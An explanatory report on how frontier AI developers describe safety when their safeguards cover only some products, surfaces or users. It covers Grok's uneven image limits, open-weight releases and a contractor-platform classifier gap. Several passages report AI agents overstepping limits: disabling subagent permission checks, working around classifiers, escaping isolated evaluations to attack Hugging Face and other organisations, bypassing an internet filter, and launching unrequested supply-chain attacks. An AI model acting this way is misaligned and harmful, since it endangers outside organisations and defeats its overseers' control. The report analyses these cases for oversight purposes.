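# How frontier AI developers report safety when some of their products lack durable safeguards

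## What does a safety report cover, and what makes a safeguard durable?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. They publish documents about what their models can do, what serious harm could result, and which safeguards are in place to prevent it. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, or checking who the customer is. Few safeguards apply everywhere. A developer may run a filter in its public app, switch it off for a vetted laboratory, and then describe both in one sentence about how safe its models are. A sentence, rating or number that describes safety across a whole company is an aggregate claim. Such a claim can be a half-truth, which is literally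 true but misleading because it omits a fact the reader needs. To judge an aggregate claim, a reader has to know what it covers and how durable the safeguards behind it are.

### Models, products and deployment surfaces

A model consists of its weights, the numbers fixed by training. A product is something a developer builds around a model and offers under a name and a price. A deployment surface is any way people or programs reach the model: an app, a programming interface (API) that other software sends requests to, a government version, a platform for contractors, the developer's own internal use, or a download of the weights. A developer's portfolio is all of its models and all the surfaces on which they run.

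Several products can use the same model weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the general public and has added safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as researchers. Anthropic has relaxed some of those safeguards in Mythos 5.1 and gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same account of who can use each product.

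The weights of Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are equally capable, but safeguards limit what Fable's users can do with them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of crashes in an older version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. With safeguards off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, though the test environment lacked some of the browser's outer defences. Anthropic reports no such score for Fable 5.1. Fable's blocking system triggered consistently across the cyber tests, and on most interfaces flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users get roughly that model's hacking ability.

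Claude Security scans a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic offers it to every Claude Enterprise customer. These customers therefore benefit from the restricted model without direct access to it. The safeguard for the public is presumably the narrowness of the task.

Anthropic describes the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 inconsistently. The system card's summary mentions "more permissive safeguards", but a later passage on testing says that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". The first description is closer to what life scientists receive. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, they get safeguards suited to professional research, and all other safeguards stay in place. The second description fits the cyber tests, which Anthropic ran with safeguards off.

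### The main layers of safeguard

Refusal training uses examples and feedback to teach a model to decline dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its review of such measures that this training changes the model's behavior but not its underlying abilities.

A blocking classifier is a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and stops those it classifies as dangerous. Some systems also check the main model's internal activity. For cybersecurity on Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic this way and passes on whatever looks relevant. A second language model then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's output into account.

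Monitoring looks for misuse in records of past activity by users and models, and it can be slower and more thorough because nobody is waiting for an answer. Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards.

Developers vet users to decide who may have access to what. Vetting often comes with an exemption, which lets a named customer or group use a model without a safeguard that applies to others. Anthropic lets some users work with models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, and Mythos 5.1 is in effect an exemption offered as a product.

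Weight security keeps outsiders from copying a model's weights. Under the safety levels Anthropic used in 2025, the baseline level required defences against opportunistic theft, and the next level required defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

Only some of these layers stay with the model wherever it is deployed. Refusal training does, because it is part of the weights. Classifiers, monitoring and vetting belong to the service around the model, so a developer has to set them up on each surface. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the training data. The effect of that filtering would stay with the weights too, but the Forum warns that a user can restore the missing knowledge by training the model further or supplying the information in a prompt.

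### What "durable" means

As a working definition, a safeguard is durable if users cannot remove it and it stays in force unless the developer openly decides to end it. Researchers use the term mainly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, to describe safeguards that survive such changes. The definition has to be broader for a whole company, where a safeguard may fail to last because users can remove it, because the developer adopted it only temporarily, or because it depends on a setting that somebody can switch off unnoticed.

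Someone who holds a model's weights, whether published or stolen, can remove its safeguards. Fine-tuning, a short course of further training on new examples, can undo refusal training, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. A classifier is even easier to remove, because a person who runs the weights on their own machine doesn't have to install it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the AI Lab Watch blog, distinguishes between users who reach a model through an API, where the developer holds the weights and can impose safeguards, and people who have the weights and can easily disable them.

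A temporary safeguard may work well, but nobody has promised to keep it. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Attackers can trick such a system into leaking private data by hiding instructions in a web page. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company therefore disabled the product's memory at launch, restricted its network requests, and made it pause on sensitive sites when the user stopped watching. OpenAI noted that it might revisit each of these measures, so anyone who reads the card knows they may change. But if someone counts such a measure towards a general rating, readers may go on relying on the rating after the measure has been removed.

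A safeguard can also be switched off without anyone noticing. Blocking classifiers are open to this failure because they are separate from the model. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* reports that Anthropic describes the safeguards on Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, as a layer of configuration that it applies when the model runs, distinct from the weights. A surface that lacked this layer by mistake would still give fluent answers, and honest customers would have little reason to complain. The settings that limit what a model may do can fail in the same way, and the model itself can change them. By monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched subagents, helper copies that take on part of a task, with their permission checks disabled. Together with cases of the model working around classifiers and broken checks,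 these made up less than 0.01% of the completions that the company monitored.

### Four kinds of document, and what each one covers

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Each card covers a release, which may include more than one model. In May 2025 Anthropic issued a single card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, although it released Opus 4 under the stricter of two safeguard standards and Sonnet 4 under the baseline. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent covers a product. A card may also report tests of a version that customers cannot use. Anthropic took several of the biology scores in its September 2026 card from an earlier "helpful-only" version, with the safeguards against harmful requests removed, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

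A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy as of December 2025. All twelve policies included deployment safeguards, eleven included security for model weights, and nine set capability thresholds at which stronger protection becomes necessary. These policies can change what a company builds. Anthropic, for example, credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with pushing it to develop input and output classifiers. But a framework sets out what a company has committed to do, so readers can't tell from it which products a safeguard is running on today.

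A risk report is a periodic document that assesses the risk from a developer's models and safeguards taken together. Anthropic says that each of its risk reports covers all of its models at the time, and the August 2026 report describes the position on 15 July. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came later, so their system card has to explain whether they change the overall assessment. A risk report therefore comes close to assessing the whole company, but it could include every model and still miss a surface, meaning a place where one of them runs.

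An outside index grades each company as a whole. AI Lab Watch keeps such a scorecard, and its author has made a smaller one on companies' safety claims. These grades go out of date quickly. When four companies changed their claims in the summer of 2025, the author warned that parts of the smaller scorecard did not yet reflect OpenAI's GPT-5 or recent news about xAI.

Coverage is the share of models, surfaces, users or traffic to which a safeguard applies. A coverage figure is useful only with its denominator. The cyber probe on Fable 5.1, for example, screens all of that product's traffic but covers an unknown share of Anthropic's portfolio. Two other percentages are easy to confuse with coverage. One is the rate of intervention. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The other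 is the share of harmful test examples that Anthropic's classifiers flag, which the later system card reports under the heading of "coverage". It measures how well the classifiers perform where they are switched on.

### Why coverage began to matter more in 2025

To argue that a model will not help someone build a biological weapon, a developer can show that the model lacks the ability, or accept that it may have the ability and show that safeguards prevent misuse. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies relied on the first argument. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published that May, stated that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the stricter protections and that Claude Opus 4 would be its first release with them. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* described OpenAI's safeguards as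 "load-bearing" for the first time, because the company's argument for safety now depended on them. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, and Google DeepMind and xAI made similar statements about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, a month before announcing that the model required safeguards.

The companies took these measures partly as a precaution. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter protections, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Fortune (2025) acknowledged this but said that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The companies' language has since become firmer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026,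 it wrote that without safeguards people could misuse the model's cyber abilities to cause serious damage.

An argument that a model lacks a capability covers more than an argument from safeguards. If a model cannot do something, it cannot do it in the app, through the API, on a contractor's platform or on a thief's computer. One good set of tests on the weights would then cover every surface, provided nobody added the missing ability later. An argument from safeguards also requires that the safeguard is present and working on the surface in question. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes some companies' safeguards as adequate if enabled, but says it is unclear whether they are always in force. It also describes the earlier claims of incapability as poorly supported, so the old argument may have been weaker than it looked.

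A surface without the safeguard may still be safe, either because the precaution was unnecessary or because the developer has other grounds for confidence. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its baseline standard, for example, and for Mythos 5.1, vetting provides part of the protection that classifiers provide for the public. But the developer has to give those grounds for that specific surface. Otherwise, its published case for safety doesn't cover that surface, however well the classifiers perform in the main app.

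## Where do protections differ within one company?

In January 2026 xAI limited what its chatbot Grok would do with photographs of real people, but the limits applied in only some of the places where people could use Grok. Journalists, researchers and regulators kept checking the limits for months, so this case of uneven protection within one company is unusually well documented.

### The same function in different apps

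On X, the social network that xAI owns, people could edit images with Grok by asking its public account, which would post the result publicly, or by pressing an "Edit image" button. They could also use the Grok website or the standalone Grok app, where the results stayed private.

Use of Grok's public account surged after 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, estimated that the account posted just over three million sexualised images of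 men, women or children, including more than 23,000 of children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, 101 of which were sexualised images of children, and it counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

xAI's first response was a paywall. Conger and colleagues date it to 8 January, while Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) describes it as in force on 9 January. A post from the Grok account read: "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers." That was true only of public requests to the account. Thubron (2026), in *Grok image generation is now paywalled on X amid AI "undressing" controversy*, reported that people without a subscription could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its mobile app. The standalone Grok app also remained free.

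On 14 January X's safety team announced further limits that differed in scope. It said it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, and DW reported that this applied to paying subscribers too. Creating or editing any image through the account now required a subscription. X would also block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal. *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* (Thubron, 2026) reported that this geographical block covered the Grok account and "Grok on X". An account in Briefly's news digest *Grok AI* said the block also covered the Grok app, but Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not reach the app or the website.

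The next morning, Associated Press reporters tested the tools and confirmed that free users could still edit images through the button on X, on the Grok website and in the app (*Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, 2026). A free account in California could also generate images of people in bikinis. These results are consistent with X's announcement, because the worldwide block applied only to the Grok account. Thubron also relayed a test in which The Verge, a technology news site, could still undress images of real women in Britain, where the geographical block was supposed to apply. The safeguard seems to have failed there on a surface that X said it covered.

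In late December, about half of the images that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, sampled from the Grok account showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X announced its block on edits late on 14 January, so the paywall or an unannounced change probably caused most of that fall. On the Grok website and app, however, users could still obtain far more explicit images than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics also examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). This finding covers only the conversations the group collected and does not show how common such requests are in private use as a whole.

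Reuters ran a more controlled test, described in *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts to see when it would produce sexualised images without consent. They used clothed photographs of themselves and one another, according to the fuller version in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced a sexualised image for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced 29 images from 43 prompts (67%). With so few prompts, the difference could be chance.

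Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them refused. So a company could block these requests with the technology of the time. Reuters did not name the surface on which its reporters used Grok, but it contrasted "the Grok chatbot" with the public account, where far fewer of the images were appearing by then. X and xAI did not answer its detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

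In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* described dozens of sexualised images of real people that had appeared on X over the previous month. There were far fewer than in January, and Grok turned down or ignored many public requests. X gave a fuller answer this time, saying that it strictly prohibits people from using its tools to undress others, and that xAI's safeguards include prompt filters, frequent model updates and continuous monitoring of public usage. But monitoring public usage would not cover what people generate in the app, on the website or in the private Grok tab on X. Experts told NBC that this output is hard to study from outside.

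In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) concluded that the image tool had launched without proper safeguards and that both X and xAI had broken federal privacy law. He recommended that they suspend it until the safeguards were in place. According to FIPA's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026), the companies declined, and he had no power to force them.

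By October, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had stopped users in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornography in its standalone chatbot, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. The ban may not cover a picture of a colleague in a bikini, and it doesn't apply outside Britain. Ofcom, the British media regulator, had not yet decided whether X had met its legal duties.

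Thubron suspected that the paywall was a quick way to keep controversial edits out of the public feed. A more charitable explanation is that public posts spread furthest, so it made sense to deal with them first. Anyone who checked only the public account would have seen a real and large improvement and could easily have assumed that all of Grok had improved.

### Downloadable weights beside hosted products

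xAI could add its missing safeguards later because it ran every one of these surfaces. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses that option for every copy that people have already downloaded.

Meta offers its Muse Spark models as a hosted service. In August 2026 it also released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model trained with the help of Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters and can run offline on a well-equipped home computer. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* on Hugging Face, Meta "strongly" recommends deploying the model only as part of a larger system with additional guardrails. Meta also asks developers to do their own safety testing, and makes anyone who offers the model to under-18s responsible for assessing and reducing the risks.

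Some of Meta's safety results describe such a larger system. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Muse Glimmer together with filters on its inputs and outputs. Meta's list of released files includes the weights, a component for reading images and another for speeding up answers, but no filter. A person who downloads only those files therefore gets less protection than Meta had in those tests. The weights do include the results of safety training, in which Meta used examples and rewards to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, resist hidden instructions and handle private data with care. Even with that training, attacks on the model succeeded 28.4% of the time in Siren AgentDojo, a test for AI agents, compared with 25.6% and 40.3% for two open-weight models of similar size.

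Meta's main argument for releasing Muse Glimmer is that the model is too weak to add much danger. It is less capable than Muse Spark, so it falls outside the definition of "Frontier AI" in Meta's safety framework. Meta assessed it anyway and rated it "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk, cyber risk and loss of control. Only the chemical and biological rating is based on tests of Muse Glimmer itself. Meta inferred the other two from the same ratings for Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger model.

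Meta compared Muse Glimmer with other models on six chemistry and biology benchmarks, and it scored below Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, on all six. This supports the claim that the release adds little to what people could already download, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous those other models are.

Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta has said it will also release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta will then find it harder to reuse the argument that its framework doesn't apply, because that argument depends on the model being weaker than Muse Spark.

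OpenAI faced the same problem a year earlier, when it released two open-weight models on 5 August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5. OpenAI warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or withdraw access. It also told businesses that they might have to build their own protections to match those in its hosted products.

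OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that the altered model still fell short of "High", the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. For an open-weight release, this test is more informative than a test of refusals because the altered model is closer to what a capable attacker might produce. However, the result depends on how well OpenAI did the fine-tuning, and later methods may make the same weights more capable.

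### Can safeguards inside the weights last?

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues re-examined two safeguards that, according to their inventors, resisted fine-tuning. Small changes to the test, sometimes just a different random seed, could make the protection disappear. They concluded that such safeguards are very hard to evaluate and that a narrow test can easily make one look more durable than it is. A developer that calls an open-weight safeguard durable should therefore state which attacks it tried and how thoroughly.

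In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, rather than teaching a finished model to withhold the knowledge. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), more than ten times as much as finished models protected with existing methods. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

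Refusal training is far easier to undo, so this is a large gain. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a person or a search tool put it in the prompt. They were also small, and it isn't certain that the method would work as well on much larger ones.

Developers have to filter training data before or during training, so they can't add this protection to a finished model. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material from the data for gpt-oss. Meta's list of safety measures for Muse Glimmer covers only how the model should behave, and doesn't include removing dangerous knowledge.

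### Restricted and public versions of one model

Some differences in protection are deliberate and announced, as with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos products and the versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The wider release began two days later with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

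The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that nobody had asked for these attacks and that the targets were outside the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

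These results are relevant to how well vetting can replace classifiers, because even an honest tester could set off an attack they never requested. The testers may have safeguards that the Institute's version lacked, so the 29.2% is not an estimate for their use of the model. The results still mean that a case for the restricted version has to address the model's conduct as well as the customer's.

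The division between the two versions will also change. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak and to introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards. If it announces each change, the safeguards can still count as durable under the working definition.

### Internal use before or without release

Developers use models themselves before anyone else can, and sometimes never release them. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that no customer could use (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Outsiders could check the mathematics, but they couldn't test the model's safeguards because they had no access to it.

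Internal use can also harm people who have no connection with the company. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

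Anthropic had a similar failure. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during evaluations that Anthropic had set up wrongly. According to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations dated back to April, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Filters on a public app don't help in such cases. Safety depends on whether the test environment is actually cut off from the internet and whether somebody is watching the agents. Outsiders usually have to take the company's word for both until something goes wrong.

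### Stopgaps

Both companies paused some of their work after the July incidents. The long-term value of those pauses depends on what replaces them.

OpenAI first paused internal work on Astra in early August where that work did not meet its strengthened security requirements. Work could continue once it met them. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. This training was meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Neither pause withdrew products that customers were already using.

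Anthropic described its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using the riskier environments in which its models learn by trial and error, while its other training environments kept running. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

The problem recurred at OpenAI on 20 September, about three weeks after the last of the August pauses ended. An agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference is the ordinary running of a finished model, so the pause as worded went well beyond training, but it did not cover less capable models.

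Accounts of the reason for the September pause differ. Like OpenAI, Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links it to the incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

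OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI decides when it has met this condition, and without a list of the safeguards, outsiders can't check its decision. The companies made one lasting commitment in this period, to let third-party evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged this on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. These evaluators could make internal failures easier to see, but they can't replace a pause unless someone has to act on their findings.

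| Type of gap | Who is exposed | Visible from outside? | Can the developer restore the safeguard after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same function, different app (Grok on X and in its own app) | People in the photographs, whether or not they use Grok | Partly: testers can try each app but can't see private use | Yes, by adding the safeguard to each app |
| Same app, different country (Grok's geographical blocks) | People in places without the block | Yes, if testers try it from several countries | Yes, by extending the block |
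| Open weights beside hosted products (Muse Glimmer, gpt-oss) | Anyone harmed with an altered or unfiltered copy | The release is public, but most use of the copies is not | No, for copies that people have already downloaded |
| Restricted version beside a public one (GPT-6 Astra) | Possible targets of a tester or of the model itself | The division is public, but its effects are hard to check | Yes, by withdrawing access or switching classifiers on |
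| Internal use (the Hugging Face attack) | Staff and any organisation the agents can reach | Rarely, until the company or a victim reports an incident | The company can stop the model but can't undo a breach |
| Stopgap (the 2026 pauses) | Anyone who relies on the measure after it ends | Only if the company announces both the start and the end | Yes, by pausing again, though too late for harm in between |

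## What happened when a whole-company risk rating missed a set of platforms?

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the catastrophic risk from all of its models together. In August it published a second report and raised one of the February ratings from "very low but not negligible" to "low". The first assessment had left out the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and grade their answers. The classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run on those platforms for eleven months.

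### The February 2026 assessment

Anthropic introduced regular risk reports with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". It presented the first one, *Risk Report* (2026), more broadly, as an assessment of its "activities as a whole", including models that only its own staff could use.

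The report covered four kinds of catastrophe and rated each in words. One was "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, where a person or small group with few resources uses a model to make a weapon that already exists. Anthropic rated its models' contribution to this risk "very low but not negligible", with no probability attached. It gave the same rating to the risk its models add beyond the risk from other developers' models, and to the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own.

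Anthropic based the rating on dividing its models into two groups. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had the stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5 and older models had the baseline safeguards, ASL-2. Any version derived from a model had the same level as the original. Anthropic argued that the ASL-2 models were too weak to help an attacker much, even one with full access. For the ASL-3 models, it relied on safeguards, mainly blocking classifiers.

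Part of the evidence for this division came from a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%. Those who also had Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The Opus 4 score was 2.53 times the internet-only score, below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards as a precaution and has since required them for every model of similar or greater general ability. It did not repeat the trial on Opus 4.6. In February it still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk these models posed.

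Anthropic listed the customers who could use the ASL-3 models without blocking classifiers. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. Claude Gov, a version for the American government, ran on isolated networks for secret and top-secret work. Anthropic was willing to offer it without classifiers to as many authorised users as it had capacity for, and pointed out that millions of people hold the necessary clearances. A few hundred other users had exemptions. Since November 2025, Anthropic had granted exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who could show a need.

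Anthropic also disclosed weaknesses in its safeguards. It had given less priority to offline monitoring because the results had not been useful enough, and it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that its paid testers found. In a footnote, it said that if the classifiers went down and the models answered harmful questions, it would treat that period as similar to one in which attackers had a universal jailbreak, "although worse". A universal jailbreak is a technique that works across a whole subject. Anthropic expected such periods to be rare, but one had already lasted nine months on its contractor platforms.

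### Eleven months without blocking classifiers

Developers pay people to talk to their models and compare the answers, and they use these judgments in training. Some workers do red-teaming, deliberately trying to get harmful answers so that the developer can correct them. Much of this work takes place on human feedback platforms, and Anthropic found many of its workers through outside vendors.

Anthropic disclosed the gap on these platforms in its second risk report, a 186-page document published on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the disclosure in detail, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, gives the same main figures. Anthropic began releasing models with blocking classifiers in May 2025, but no conversation on the human feedback platforms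 passed through them until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a request setting, called a flag, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. Normally, when a classifier detects a dangerous request, the system blocks the answer and records the event for review. The flag switched off both the blocking and the recording. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that traffic the classifiers would have caught "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The conversations still existed, but the ones that needed attention weren't marked, so someone had to go back through the raw transcripts to find them.

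One setting had therefore disabled both the blocking of dangerous requests and the records that could have revealed the blocking was off. If it had disabled only the blocking, records of unblocked requests might have alerted somebody within days. Without those records, the platforms would have looked to reviewers like platforms where nobody asked anything dangerous.

The February report had covered every large group of people without blocking classifiers except this one.

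| Who could use ASL-3 models without blocking classifiers | How many people | Who vetted them | In the February report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of one life sciences company | Up to 10,000 | Anthropic, which reviewed the company's security and limited access to staff with a need | Yes |
| Users of Claude Gov on classified networks | As many authorised users as capacity allowed | The American government, through security clearances | Yes |
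| Other exempted users | A few hundred | Anthropic, by manual review | Yes |
| Workers on human feedback platforms | About 50,000 | Outside vendors | No |

The missing group was about five times as large as all the exemptions outside Claude Gov combined, and it had weaker vetting. In February Anthropic had argued that an attacker was unlikely to exploit an exemption, because Anthropic vetted exempted users, monitored their use and imposed security requirements on them. Vendors did the vetting on the human feedback platforms, and Anthropic wrote in August that many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people who seek known chemical or biological weapons. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

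Refusal training probably still gave some protection on these platforms. But Anthropic had said in February that it did not rely on that training alone, because many widely known jailbreaks can overcome the refusals of most current models, and without classifiers an attacker could get sustained help relatively easily.

### What the search for misuse could establish

Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for past misuse. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had the model check every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. ai.rud.is describes the material more narrowly, as the transcripts Anthropic had kept.

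Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Anthropic's staff read the remaining 62 in full, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

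Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This fits its February reasoning that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. But a worker could start a new conversation every day, and the average worker had thousands of exchanges. The better test is whether any one person returned to the same dangerous subject across many conversations.

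The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the review, which therefore gives less assurance about the group that worried Anthropic most than about ordinary workers. Anthropic had named a red-teaming job as the likely way in for an attacker. An attacker's questions would have looked like assigned work, so they would probably have been among the 378 red-teaming transcripts, not the 62 that staff read in full. Staff read 30 of those 378. Even if all 30 were innocent, a sample of that size cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that roughly one in eleven of the 378 was a problem. It is much more likely that nearly all of them were genuine red-teaming, since red-teamers are paid to ask such questions.

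The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Someone who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions may leave no single message worth flagging. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days because some campaigns become visible only across many requests.

Anthropic could carry out the review only because it still had the transcripts. Under its agreements with some customers, it keeps no transcripts, so if the same flag had been set on their traffic, Anthropic could not have reviewed it afterwards.

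### The corrected rating and a second incident

In August Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now judges that the risk from its models in February was low, one step higher than the rating it published at the time.

Anthropic raised the rating even though it found no clear misuse and called any added harm very unlikely. The review covered what contractors did, but a risk rating also has to allow for what they could have done. In February, tens of thousands of people whom Anthropic had not vetted could use its strongest released models without the main safeguard, and nobody would have received an alert. That made the risk higher than Anthropic had reported, even if none of those people misused the models.

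The discovery also reduced Anthropic's confidence in its other safeguards. The company wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which is a reason to raise a risk rating even after the fault is fixed.

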